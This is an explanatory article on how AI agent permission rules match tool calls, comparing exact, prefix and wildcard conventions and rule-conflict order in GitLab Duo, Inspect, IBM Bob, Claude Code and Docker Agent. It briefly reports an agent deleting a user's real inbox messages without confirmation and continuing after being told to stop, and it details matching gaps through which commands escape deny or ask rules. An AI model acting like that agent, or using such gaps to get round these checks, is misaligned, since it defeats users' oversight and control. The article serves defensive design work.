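# Allowlist patterns for AI agent tool permissions: exact, prefix and wildcard matching

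## What a permission rule matches

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop and equips with tools, which are functions that read files, run shell commands, send messages or query a database. Before a tool runs, the program can check the agent's request against a list of permission rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with a decision. The pattern matches requests by their name or text, and the decision determines whether those requests run immediately, wait for a person's approval or are blocked. Products offer similar decisions but interpret patterns differently. The same four-letter pattern can match one tool in one product and three in another, so someone who copies a rule between products may allow more than they intended.

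### The call and the check

A tool call is a request by the agent to run a named tool with given arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains the mechanism with a weather report. A user asks what the weather is like in Paris. The model has access to a tool named `get_weather`, and instead of an answer it returns that name with Paris as the argument. The developer's program runs the code behind the name, sends the temperature back to the model, and gets either a final answer or another tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and is blunt about the division of labour: the model never executes anything, it only produces a structured request. (For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the executing, but that is still a program and not the model.)

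When the model requests a tool call, the program compares the call with the permission rules before running it. If the decision is allow, the tool runs without a prompt. If it is ask, the program shows the call to a person and waits. If it is deny, the program blocks the call, and the model has to continue without it. In *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, the model receives the refusal and a reason for it in place of the tool's result.

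*Agentao* (2026) describes a program that checks permissions itself instead of relying on the model, because the model may misunderstand a policy or follow instructions planted in a document. The model only proposes a call, and a separate permission engine decides whether to allow it, based on the arguments, the host's policy, the current mode and information about the tool. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation of Claude Code, its coding agent, where written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program permits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts what can happen when an agent has instructions but no separate check. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and continued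 after she told it to stop.

Permission rules check only the tool call itself, so a shell command that has started can launch other programs that the rules never check. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of university lecture slides, therefore separates when an agent must ask for permission from what it can touch, and leaves much of the second to a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. A call that matches no specific rule falls to a default, which may be a catch-all rule or a mode that the user has chosen for the session.

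### Why people write allow rules

If the default is ask, an agent without any rules looks safe but is tiresome to use. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in their later survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

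Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and should be approved. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its single actions, which suggests that they read the two differently. This is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop examining them.

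Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding session and, partway through, swapped a plainly dangerous command into one permission prompt. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers in a post arguing for its own automated reviewer, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to someone guarding a production database. These limitations explain the decline over a session less easily.

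Prompts also have some use. In one arm of Yan's study, people without a software background decided on 18 plainly worded actions one at a time and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. But 18 actions is not many, and "read recent bank transactions" is much easier to judge than a line of shell code.

An allow rule ideally removes only the prompts that a person would have approved anyway. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, according to a post by Anthropic. In the same count, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which allow nearly as much because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. The post does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are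 shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule for the shell had in effect allowed every command.

Many rules are created in the middle of a task, when a person picks "don't ask again" in a permission prompt. The saved pattern can match more than the command shown on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Some people turn prompts off altogether instead of using rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, actions were approved automatically.

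### A pattern is a set of calls

It helps to think of a pattern as the set of calls that it matches. Write *C* for all the calls an agent could make, and *M(p)* for the calls in *C* that the pattern *p* matches. Two patterns with the same *M(p)* are the same rule, even if they are written differently. If two products interpret the same pattern differently, it is a different rule in each product.

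Take an agent with five tools, named `read`, `read_file`, `read_credentials`, `bash` and `bash_session`, and an author who wants to say something about reading. There are at least four things the author's rule could mean:

| Rule text and reading | `read` | `read_file` | `read_credentials` | `bash` | `bash_session` | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read`, exact match | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
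| `read`, implicit prefix match | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| `read_*`, explicit wildcard | no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| `read*`, explicit wildcard | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |

An exact match covers only the identical name. An implicit prefix match covers every name that begins with the rule's text, although nothing in the rule shows this. An explicit wildcard shows it with a `*`, which stands for any text, including none. `read` as an implicit prefix and `read*` therefore match the same names, but a reviewer can see the breadth of `read*` without knowing the product. Someone who reads a bare `read` as exact, in a product that treats it as a prefix, misses two tools that the rule also matches, one of which returns credentials.

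The pattern `read_*` does not match a tool named `read`, because the name must contain the underscore. The underscore also keeps the pattern from matching longer words that begin with "read", so `read*` matches `readjust_budget` but `read_*` does not. However, `read_*` allows any text after the underscore, so it matches `read_credentials` as well as `read_file`.

The author probably wanted to match only `read` and `read_file`. No single pattern of this kind can do that. The two names end in different letters, so a pattern that matches both must end in `*`, but any such pattern also matches every other name that starts with `read`. The author needs either two exact rules or a broad allow rule with a deny rule for `read_credentials`. Whether the deny rule works depends on how the product resolves conflicts between rules.

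The table shows the tool inventory on one particular day. An exact rule will still cover the same name next month, but the set of tools that `read*` matches grows whenever somebody installs one with a matching name, without any change to the rule. Even if the author checked the full list of tools when writing the wildcard, that check didn't cover tools added later.

The shell tool `bash` takes a whole command line as its argument, so a rule that names the tool exactly still allows every command. Products therefore let rule authors write patterns for the command as well as the tool's name, and the same four readings apply to commands. Even an exact match on a command fixes only its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a Python setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains.

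### Four ways to get a pattern wrong

A pattern over-matches if it matches calls that the rule's author did not intend, and it under-matches if it misses calls that the author did intend. A pattern can do both at once. If the author wanted to match `read` and `read_file`, then `read_*` over-matches because it also matches `read_credentials`, and it under-matches because it misses `read`.

The effect of a matching mistake depends on whether the rule allows or denies. An allow rule that matches too much runs actions that no one has reviewed. For example, allowing `read*` to avoid approving file reads can also let the agent fetch credentials without a prompt. If an allow rule matches too little, the worst immediate result is a needless prompt, such as one for `read_file` when the rule is an exact `read`. A deny rule that matches too much blocks legitimate work, so denying `read*` to protect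 credentials can also stop the agent from opening source files. A deny rule that matches too little misses actions it was meant to block. An exact deny on `bash`, for instance, does not block `bash_session`.

"Past the rule" does not yet mean that the action runs. The other rules and the default still apply, and if the default is ask, a person gets a prompt. The gap becomes dangerous when a broad allow rule stands behind it. The instructor who wrote *Permissions and sandboxing* shows students his or her own settings as a warning: one rule allows every shell command, and about twenty deny rules guard against famous disasters. A deny list, the slides point out, cannot block what it does not match, and with that allow rule in place everything it fails to match runs at once. (The instructor gets by on other habits, such as committing and pushing all work and reviewing the changes.)

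The errors also differ in how soon they become apparent. Users notice a needless prompt or a blocked file read within minutes and fix the rule. An allow rule that is too broad, or a deny rule that misses a case, causes no visible problem until a call runs that should not have. The mistakes that remain in a rule file over time are therefore likely to be the dangerous ones.

The usual advice is therefore to write allow patterns narrowly and deny patterns broadly, so that mistakes show up as unnecessary prompts or blocked commands, which users notice. The slides recommend waiting until a particular prompt becomes a nuisance, then adding an allow rule only if you can justify skipping the prompt. Product designers also build some of this asymmetry into the matching. Claude Code accepts certain wildcards in deny rules that it ignores in allow rules. Its auto mode, which hands most approvals to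 a classifier, sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code but keeps narrow ones.

Yan's paper measures the tradeoff between silent misses and needless interruptions for a somewhat different matcher, in which a language model sorts tools into categories such as deleting or spending, and the user's rules apply to the categories. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action over 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they should have left alone. Sending the doubtful cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. Text patterns will have different error rates but involve the same tradeoff.

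The advice to keep allow rules narrow underestimates the harm of needless prompts. One does little harm, but after several hundred, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty. Allow rules that are too narrow keep the prompts coming, and people who have had enough tend to allow everything. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses prompts. So it makes little sense to keep allow rules as narrow as possible. A pattern that covers only the twenty harmless commands a person runs all day is likely to do more for safety than an exact rule for one of them. Broad deny rules have a similar limit, because people will soon remove a rule that keeps blocking legitimate work.

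Ask rules fall between allow and deny rules. An ask rule that matches too many calls only causes extra prompts, but one that matches too few fails in the same way as a deny rule that does, because an allow rule may let the missed calls run without asking the user.

### When several rules match

Broad deny rules and narrow allow rules are bound to overlap. Suppose that an author denies `read*` and allows `read_file`, and the agent calls `read_file`. Both rules match. Products settle such a conflict in one of five ways:

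- Strictest decision wins: deny beats ask and ask beats allow, however narrow each pattern is, so the program blocks the call, as Yan's prototype would.
- Numbered priority: each rule carries a rank and the highest-ranking match decides, as with the tool approvals in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), so the outcome depends on the ranks the author assigned.
- First match: the rule written first decides, as in *MetaPermit*, so `read_file` runs only if the author put the allow rule above the deny rule.
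- Last match: the rule written last decides, so the same file, read by the opposite convention, gives the opposite answer.
- Specificity ordering: the narrowest pattern decides, so `read_file` runs wherever its rule stands in the file.

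## GitLab Duo and Inspect: what a rule without a wildcard matches

Products differ in what a rule without a wildcard matches. GitLab, which hosts software projects, first built approvals that each covered one exact call. Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, treats a plain tool name as a prefix, so the rule also covers longer names that start with it. Someone who writes rules under the wrong convention will either keep getting approval prompts or allow tools they didn't mean to allow.

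### GitLab's exact approvals

GitLab Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, includes an agent that works in code editors and in a terminal program, the Duo CLI. The agent asks the user before it reads a file or runs a command. GitLab's *[DAP] Remember command/tool approvals*, the issue that proposed saving these approvals, describes users clicking "Approve tool" repeatedly during searches and test runs. It proposes a second button, so that "Approve" would run the call once and "Approve for Session" would also remember it until the session ended.

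GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* describes an early plan that treated tools differently according to their risk. One approval of a search or file-reading tool would have covered all its later uses, while an approval to run a command or change a file would have covered only later uses with the same arguments. Users instead got exact matching for every tool. A later issue, GitLab's *[DAP][Approvals] Allow monolith to handle pattern based approvals*, lists file reads among the cases where users had to approve each new set of arguments. The developers also dropped a design that stored approvals in an editable file on the user's machine, which they thought might create security vulnerabilities, and stored them on GitLab's server instead.

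GitLab matches calls by hash, a short fingerprint computed from text of any length. Changing even one character of the text produces an unrelated fingerprint. When a user approves a call for the session, GitLab stores a hash of the tool's name and arguments. It hashes each later call the same way and runs the call if that hash is already stored. Otherwise, it prompts the user.

This check matches only identical arguments. Suppose a user approves `npm install`, which installs a JavaScript project's packages. If the agent then tries `npm install express`, the changed arguments produce a different hash, and GitLab prompts the user for approval again. It would also prompt for `ls -al` after the user had approved `ls -la`, although both commands list the same files.

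A saved approval's *M(p)* therefore contains a single call. The approval can hardly over-match, at least on the text of the call, but it constantly under-matches. It works for an agent that runs the same test suite twenty times while debugging, which was a large part of the original complaint, but doesn't help one that runs twenty different commands. It must be close to useless for file edits, since the arguments include the new text and an agent seldom makes the same edit twice.

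### The wildcard tier and its removal

GitLab's developers made their case for something broader in GitLab's *[DAP] Enable tool approval with wildcard/pattern approvals*. They called exact matching the safest possible default and the correct one for dangerous tools, but thought it caused needless friction when a user was happy to trust a tool broadly. Their example was someone running a series of `npm` commands, who should not have to approve each one. They proposed a third choice:

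| User's choice | What GitLab stores | What later runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | nothing | nothing |
| Approve tool for session | a hash of the tool's name and arguments | the identical call |
| Approve all uses for session | the tool's name and `*` | any call to that tool |

The `npm` example doesn't fit this design very well. The agent runs `npm` through a general tool, `run_command`, so approving all uses of that tool approves every command, including those unrelated to `npm`. The plan's stated goal was to reduce approval fatigue without compromising the existing security floor. That floor remains intact only for users who never pick the third option for `run_command`.

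The developers later built a narrower feature that suited the example better. GitLab's *feat(approval): Allow for pattern approvals with wildcards*, the code change that added it, lets a user approve a pattern such as `git checkout *`. For command tools, GitLab extracts the readable command from the call's arguments and compares it with the pattern. In the developers' test, the pattern approves `git checkout main` but not a command that deletes files. A pattern can't be matched against a hash, which keeps none of the original text, so GitLab stores patterns in a separate list. A call runs if it matches an entry in either list.

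The comparison uses Ruby's `File.fnmatch`, which tests a pattern against a whole text. A pattern without a wildcard therefore still matches only identical text, so `git checkout` would not match `git checkout main`. To cover more than one command, the user has to write a `*`.

A rule with a visible wildcard can still match too much. `git checkout main` switches to another branch of a project, while `git checkout .` discards uncommitted changes in the current directory, and `git checkout *` matches both. Patterns also create more work for the developers, whose follow-up list includes a separate check on `git` commands that relied on a list of forbidden forms. They considered it safe but laborious to maintain, and wanted to replace it with a list of permitted forms for each `git` subcommand.

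GitLab (2026) released pattern approval in version 19.1 on June 18. The new button was labeled "Approve all uses of this tool for session", but according to the release notes, it approved only calls whose arguments matched the approved pattern. The label matched the broad tier from the original plan. It might have deterred cautious users from clicking the button, or led hurried ones to think they had approved every use of the tool.

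GitLab removed pattern-based approval on July 10, 22 days after the release, according to the version history in the Duo CLI's help pages, which gives no reason. The removal is a little surprising because GitLab's *Duo CLI GA* had listed pattern approvals among the features to deliver before the CLI became generally available. In the current documentation, GitLab again offers three choices: approve once, approve these exact arguments for the session (if an administrator has turned that on) or deny.

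The current CLI also has an auto mode, in which the agent can run any shell command without asking. It is off by default, and an organisation's settings for tools that must always prompt or never run still apply. A user who is tired of approving `npm` commands one at a time can't allow `npm` alone, and has to either keep approving exact commands or turn on auto mode. GitLab's removal of patterns therefore makes auto mode more tempting, even though auto mode allows far more than `npm *` would.

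GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a plan now on pause, would give users a permissions file that lasts beyond one session. An allow entry that names only a tool, such as `read_file`, would cover every use of that tool, whatever file it reads. Text inside a pattern would presumably still have to match exactly. The plan's sample file allows `npm *` but asks before `npm publish *` and `npm run deploy`. When several rules match, the strictest decision applies.

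If the file used the same matching as the session patterns, the ask rule `npm publish *` would not match a plain `npm publish`, because the pattern requires a space. The ask rule `npm run deploy` would not match the same command with an extra option. Both calls would fall through to the allow rule and run. The sample shows that an author can describe the right exceptions in words but write patterns that match too few commands.

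### Inspect reads a bare name as a prefix

Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Researchers use it to give a model a task and a set of tools and record what happens. In place of the usual decisions, its policies pair a tool pattern with an approver, which is a piece of code that decides about each call. The built-in `human` approver prompts a person, so it works like an ask rule. The `auto` approver gives a fixed answer, which is to approve unless the author sets another. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* introduces them with this policy:

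```yaml
approvers:
  - name: human
    tools: ["bash", "python"]

  - name: auto
    tools: "*"
```

Inspect goes through the list from the top. If the model calls `bash`, the first entry matches and a person decides. If it calls `read_file`, the first entry does not match, so the call reaches the catch-all rule at the end and runs without a prompt. The catch-all matters because Inspect rejects any call that no entry matches. If the author deleted it, the model could no longer read files at all. If the author moved it to the top, the `auto` approver would approve everything and the person would never see a prompt. (An approver can also escalate a call, which passes it to the next matching entry, but `auto` does not do so in this policy.)

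In Inspect, an entry that contains none of the characters `*`, `?` and `[` is an implicit prefix match, so `bash` also covers a tool named `bash_session`. If an entry contains any of these characters, Inspect treats it as a glob, a pattern with wildcards, which must match the whole tool name. Adding a wildcard can therefore remove matches. `*bash` matches `bash` but not `bash_session`, because nothing in the pattern covers the text after "bash".

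Prefix matching is helpful for the policy above. Someone who wants a person to review shell commands probably wants that for every shell tool, including any they forgot or a colleague adds later. With an exact match on `bash`, `bash_session` would fall through to the catch-all and run without review.

The same convention can cause trouble for custom approvers. The guide sketches one that checks shell commands against a list containing `ls`, `echo` and `cat`, and assigns it to `bash`. Because `bash` is matched as a prefix, the approver will also receive calls to `bash_session`. If that tool names its arguments differently, the approver may look for the command in the wrong place.

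Unlike a tool-name pattern, an argument pattern must always match the whole value. Argument patterns let a policy single out some actions of a tool that performs many kinds, such as Inspect's `computer` tool, which presses keys and clicks the mouse. In the guide's example, one entry sends calls to a person if `action` is `key`, another does so if `action` matches `*_click`, and a catch-all approves the rest. The pattern `*_click` covers `left_click`, `right_click` and the other clicks, but `key` matches only `key`. The first entry therefore treats `computer` as a prefix while requiring an exact match for `key`.

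If an entry lists several arguments, the call must include all of them and each must match, but the call may also have arguments that the entry doesn't mention. Inspect compares strings as they are and converts other values to JSON text, so the pattern for the number 10 is `"10"`, in quotation marks, which doesn't match `10.0`. Argument patterns are case-sensitive on every operating system, and tool names are case-sensitive on all but Windows, so a policy written on another system may match slightly more there.

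### The same over-match, twice

Suppose the available tools are `read`, `read_file`, `read_credentials`, `bash` and `bash_session`, and a policy author writes `read` to mean only the tool with that name. In the first policy below, the author wants to send `read` to a person and have a catch-all approve everything else. In the second, the author wants to approve `read` automatically and send everything else to a person.

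| Tool called | `read` to human, `*` to auto | `read` to auto, `*` to human |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | prompt | runs |
| `read_file` | prompt, unintended | runs, unintended |
| `read_credentials` | prompt, unintended | runs, unintended |
| `bash` | runs | prompt |
| `bash_session` | runs | prompt |

The word `read` matches the same three tools in both policies. In the first, the mistake costs some extra prompts, and the person may even be glad to see the one for `read_credentials`. In the second, the agent can fetch credentials and nobody hears about it. (The first policy is hardly safe overall, since it runs both shell tools unreviewed, but the author asked for that by writing the catch-all.)

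Under the first policy, the prompt for `read_file` gives the author a chance to notice how Inspect matches names. An author who assumes `read` matches only that exact name gets no such hint under the second policy.

The API reference makes this misreading likely. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.approval*, in a version that does not yet list argument patterns, says that the tools in a policy "can be full tool names or globs". A reader would naturally conclude that a full name matches only that name, that anything broader needs a wildcard, and that the second policy therefore approves one tool. The sentence correctly describes what a policy can contain, but it omits how Inspect matches a full name, which the longer guide explains in one line.

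UK AISI's *Approvers* shows a clearer way to write such a rule. Its sample policy automatically approves tools that match `harmless*`. Under Inspect's rules, `harmless` would match the same names, so the `*` only shows readers that the rule matches by prefix. A team could require the `*` in every automatic approval rule, so that a bare name there always looks like a mistake.

### Writing an exact match in Inspect

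A bare name cannot be exact in Inspect, and the guide describes no sign that marks the end of a name. The rules it does state nevertheless leave a way to write one. In a glob, square brackets enclose a set of characters, any one of which may stand at that position. A set with only one character in it matches only that character. `[r]ead` should therefore match `read` and nothing else: the bracket makes the pattern a glob, a glob must match the whole name, and this one leaves no room for further text. (On Windows it would also match `Read`.)

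The guide never suggests using a one-character set in a tool name, though it does use one to match a literal bracket in an argument. The purpose of the set isn't obvious, so a colleague who saw `[r]ead` in a policy file might well simplify it to `read` and restore the prefix match without realizing it. The author should at least leave a comment explaining the brackets.

Inspect also still accepts an older syntax that puts one argument inside the tool pattern, as in `computer(action='key'`. With this syntax, the tool's name must match exactly. If `read` takes a file path in an argument named `path`, then `read(path='*'` would match every call to `read` that includes a path, but no call to `read_file`. The older syntax supports only one string argument, and the guide recommends the newer syntax wherever possible.

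Most authors will probably find it simplest to rely on the order of the entries, which a reader can understand. An entry that sends `read_*` to a person catches `read_file` and `read_credentials` first if it is above the entry that approves `read`. The result is still not an exact match, because a tool added later named `readjust_budget` would run without a prompt.

### Prefixes of whole commands

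A prefix rule leaves much more open for commands than for tool names, because a command line can continue indefinitely, while tool names are short and a project may have only a few dozen of them. According to IBM's *Approval settings*, the coding agent IBM Bob automatically approves any command whose full string begins with an entry in the approved list. The sample list contains mostly commands that display things, such as `cat`, `ls`, `grep`, `git log` and `git status`.

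Some of this breadth is intended. A person who approves `git log` wants it to work with different options and files, and an exact match would bring back the repeated prompts that GitLab's users complained about. IBM's sample also names individual `git` subcommands. An entry for `git` alone would approve commands that upload changes as well as those that only view them.

The entry controls only how the command begins, so `cat` displays whatever file the agent names next, including a file of passwords. IBM's description also doesn't mention a boundary after the prefix. If Bob compares the text character by character, `ls` matches `lsof`, a different program that lists open files, and `tail`, which shows the end of a file, matches `tailscale`, which manages a private network. Neither is likely to come up often, but whoever wrote the list did not choose to approve them.

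This general kind of check, which matches a text prefix without requiring a boundary after it, has caused security flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, which gives agents access to files (CVE-2025-53110), and in its coding agent, Claude Code (CVE-2026-24052).

Bob also has a list of denied commands, which overrides the approved list. In IBM's sample, it contains `rm`, which deletes files. IBM does not say whether denied entries are also prefixes. If they are, `rm` also blocks `rmdir`, which removes only empty directories. An author can narrow an approved prefix by adding words, as IBM did with `git log`, but IBM describes no way to approve a command without also approving longer commands that begin with it.

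## Claude Code: explicit wildcards, with deny rules first

In Claude Code, a command pattern without a wildcard matches one exact command, and a `*` marks each place where the text may vary. A reviewer can therefore mostly tell how broad a rule is by reading it. When rules conflict, Claude Code applies the strictest one. This makes deny rules dependable but leaves almost no way to write an exception to one.

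### Exact commands and visible wildcards

A rule consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a specifier in parentheses that limits the rule to some of the tool's calls. For example, `Bash(npm run build)` covers only that command in Bash, the shell tool. `Bash` and `Bash(*)` both cover every shell command.

The `*` can also stand for spaces, so one wildcard can cover several arguments. A space before a final `*` acts as a boundary:

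| Rule | `ls` | `ls -la` | `lsof` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Bash(ls)` | yes | no | no |
| `Bash(ls *)` | yes | yes | no |
| `Bash(ls:*)` | yes | yes | no |
| `Bash(ls*)` | yes | yes | yes |

In Claude Code, a rule that ends in a space and `*` also matches the command with nothing after it, so `ls *` matches a plain `ls`. Read literally, the pattern would require the space and exclude a plain `ls`, just as GitLab's `npm publish *` would miss a plain `npm publish`. Claude Code makes this exception only when the final `*` is the rule's only wildcard. According to Anthropic, `Bash(* --help *)` matches `npm --help x` but not `npm --help`.

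The `ls` rules are a clear example but would make a poor allow list. Claude Code already treats `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and a number of other commands as read-only and normally runs them without a prompt, so allowing `Bash(ls*)` changes almost nothing for `ls` itself. The rule also allows `lsof` and any other program whose name starts with `ls`.

At the end of a pattern, `:*` means the same as a space followed by `*`. Anywhere else, the colon is an ordinary character, so `Bash(git:* push)` doesn't match any `git` command. If it is a deny rule, the author may discover the mistake only after a push has gone through. Similarly, Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` but never applies it to file changes, because it checks those only against `Edit` rules.

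An exact rule can approve some commands that a broad pattern can't. For example, `Bash(find *)` doesn't approve `find` commands that delete files, but the exact rule `Bash(find build -type f -delete)` approves that one command. Users can't write an exact rule for a command that contains a `*`, because Claude Code reads any `*` in a rule as a wildcard. They have to approve such a command every time or write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can approve or block the call.

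### Where the wildcard stands

The word after `git`, called the subcommand, determines what the program does. `Bash(git log *)` fixes the subcommand and lets only the options and file names vary, so it covers ways of viewing a project's history. `Bash(git * main)` fixes the last word and lets the subcommand vary, so it matches both `git log --oneline main`, which displays history, and `git push origin main`, which uploads changes to a shared server. It also matches options placed before the subcommand, including one that can make `git` run another program. `Bash(* --version)` matches any program, as long as the command ends in `--version`.

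Claude Code's older notation, `:*`, could match only prefixes. On January 7, Anthropic (2026) added support for wildcards at any position and gave `Bash(git * main)` as one of three examples. In May, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still included the rule in a sample allow list. On August 25, Anthropic added a startup warning for allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand, and the changelog used `Bash(git * main)` as its example of a rule that triggers the warning.

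The May sample also denied `Bash(git push *)`. This blocks `git push origin main`, which matches both the allow rule and the deny rule, because the deny rule wins. But a push with an option between `git` and `push` doesn't match the deny rule, because it no longer begins with `git push`. If that command ends in `main`, the broad allow rule lets it run. If the sample had allowed only `git log *`, the same command would have led to a prompt under the default settings.

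Anthropic now advises writing out the command to allow and replacing the parts that vary after the subcommand with `*`. This works for `git` but not for programs whose job is to start other programs. For example, `devbox run` runs whatever command follows it inside a prepared development environment, so `Bash(devbox run *)` allows any command, including one that deletes the project. Rules for these programs have to include the inner command, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`, and each additional inner command needs its own rule.

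### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code checks a call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first of these lists with a match decides, however narrow each pattern is. Write *D*, *Q* and *A* for the sets of calls that the deny, ask and allow rules match. Claude Code then

- blocks *D*,
- prompts for *Q* \ *D*, the calls in *Q* that are not in *D*, and
- runs *A* \ (*D* ∪ *Q*), the calls in *A* that are in neither of the other sets.

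Anthropic illustrates the consequence with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud services. Suppose a rule file denies `Bash(aws *)` and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which lists the user's storage. When the agent requests `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code matches it to the deny rule and blocks it without checking the allow list. The allow rule names this exact command, but it can never take effect because the deny rule also covers everything it matches. Since January 9, 2026, Claude Code has warned users about unreachable rules and suggested how to fix them.

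Because deny rules are checked first, no allow rule, however specific, can weaken them. This matters because Claude Code combines rules from a user's own settings, a file shared by a project's developers, and managed settings from an organisation's administrators. A developer who downloads a project with a generous allow list keeps all their own deny rules, and the project can add deny rules that the developer's allow rules can't override. Claude Code also applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but holds back its allow rules until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

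The price is that nobody can write "no AWS commands except this one" as a pair of command rules. There are several substitutes, all with drawbacks:

- The author can drop the deny rule and keep the allow rule. The other `aws` commands then fall to the default, which replaces a firm block with a prompt that a tired user may approve.
- The author can deny the dangerous `aws` commands one by one, and will probably forget some.
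- The user can switch to `dontAsk` mode, which refuses every call that would otherwise need a prompt. This gives the desired result for `aws` but also applies to every other tool.
- The author can write a hook that blocks all `aws` commands except `aws s3 ls`. The deny rule has to go in this case too, because Claude Code applies deny rules even to calls that a hook has approved.

This seems a reasonable tradeoff for an organisation's prohibitions. An administrator who denies `aws *` would rather hear complaints about a blocked listing command than discover that a project file had restored access to part of the cloud account. A developer working alone benefits less, because they would be asking for an exception to a rule they wrote themselves.

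Rules about files do allow exceptions. Suppose an author denies `Read(*.env)`, because files with that ending often hold passwords and keys, but wants the agent to read `sample.env`. A second deny entry below the first, `Read(!sample.env)`, makes that exception. The exclamation mark removes the file from the deny rule, so no allow rule has to override it. Order matters here because a `!` rule affects only the rules above it. It also affects only rules from the same source, so a project's file can't make an exception to an administrator's deny rule. Anthropic describes no equivalent for commands.

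The deny-first order has also had exceptions. Until November 6, 2026, Claude Code could prompt for a command that matched an exact ask rule from the current session, even if a broader deny rule also matched; it now refuses the command. Users can also install mods, which are add-ons that can answer permission checks. On a machine without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

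### Docker Agent checks allow before ask

Docker Agent, Docker's tool for running AI agents, also checks deny rules first, but it then checks allow rules before ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*. In the same notation, it blocks *D*, runs *A* \ *D* and considers the ask rules only for *Q* \ (*A* ∪ *D*).

A user might want the agent to run `git` commands freely but check with a person before each push. In Claude Code, the user would allow `Bash(git *)` and add an ask rule for `Bash(git push *)`. In Docker Agent, the user would allow `shell:cmd=git *` and add an ask rule for `shell:cmd=git push*`, where `cmd` is the argument that holds the command. If the agent then requests `git push origin main`, Claude Code prompts because it checks the ask rule before the allow rule, while Docker Agent checks the allow rule first and runs the push.

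| What the author wants | Claude Code | Docker Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `git`, but ask before `git push` | prompts for the push | runs the push |
| Ask before `git`, but allow `git log` | prompts for `git log` | runs `git log` |
| Allow `git`, but deny `git push` | blocks the push | blocks the push |
| Deny `aws`, but allow `aws s3 ls` | blocks the listing | blocks the listing |

Each product supports only one of the first two wishes. In Docker Agent, an allow rule prevents any ask rule from interrupting the call, which is useful for an agent that works overnight with nobody there to answer. But misunderstanding Docker Agent's order has worse consequences. An author who misunderstands Claude Code's order gets a needless prompt for `git log`, while one who misunderstands Docker Agent's order lets the agent upload changes to a shared server without asking. Docker warns about this and tells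 authors to narrow or remove the allow rule, which for `git` means listing the permitted subcommands.

The ask rules in a Docker Agent file have very little effect. They apply only to calls that no other rule matches, and most of those would lead to a prompt anyway. Some of the safety modes a user can choose for the session also override them. In `balanced` mode, Docker Agent runs commands it recognises as safe and asks about the rest, and in `autonomous` mode it runs everything that no deny rule or mandatory check stops. But an ask rule that the user sets during the session still prompts in these modes.

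Docker's sample rules also lack the boundary that the space provides in Claude Code's rules. The sample for a "safe shell agent" allows `find*` and `ls*`, the second of which also matches `lsof`. The sample denies `rm*`, but under Docker's stated rules a `find` command that deletes files would match the allow list and run.

### Broader matching in deny rules

In Claude Code, a pattern can match different calls depending on which list it is in. In several cases, Anthropic has made the same pattern match more calls as a deny rule than as an allow rule.

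A shell command can begin by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. When Claude Code applies an allow rule for `npm test *`, it ignores such a setting only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones. When it applies a deny or ask rule, it ignores any setting. (A command line that joins several commands gets similar treatment: every part needs approval to run without a prompt, but one forbidden part is enough to block it.)

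Folder rules follow the same principle. `Read(src/**)` as an allow rule covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current one, but as a deny rule it covers any folder named `src`, at any depth. If a file is a link to another file, an allow rule has to match both the link and its target, while a deny rule has to match only one.

Deny and ask rules can also match a single setting of a tool. For example, the deny rule `Agent(model:opus)` stops Claude Code from starting a helper agent with `model` set to `opus`. Allow rules can't do this, because one acceptable setting doesn't make the whole call safe.

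With these differences, the matcher follows the usual advice to allow narrowly and deny broadly, so users get some protection even if they don't know that advice. The drawback is that moving a rule from the deny list to the allow list does not simply reverse its effect. A user who moves `Read(src/**)` this way will still get prompts for some previously blocked files that are outside the folders Claude Code can read by default.

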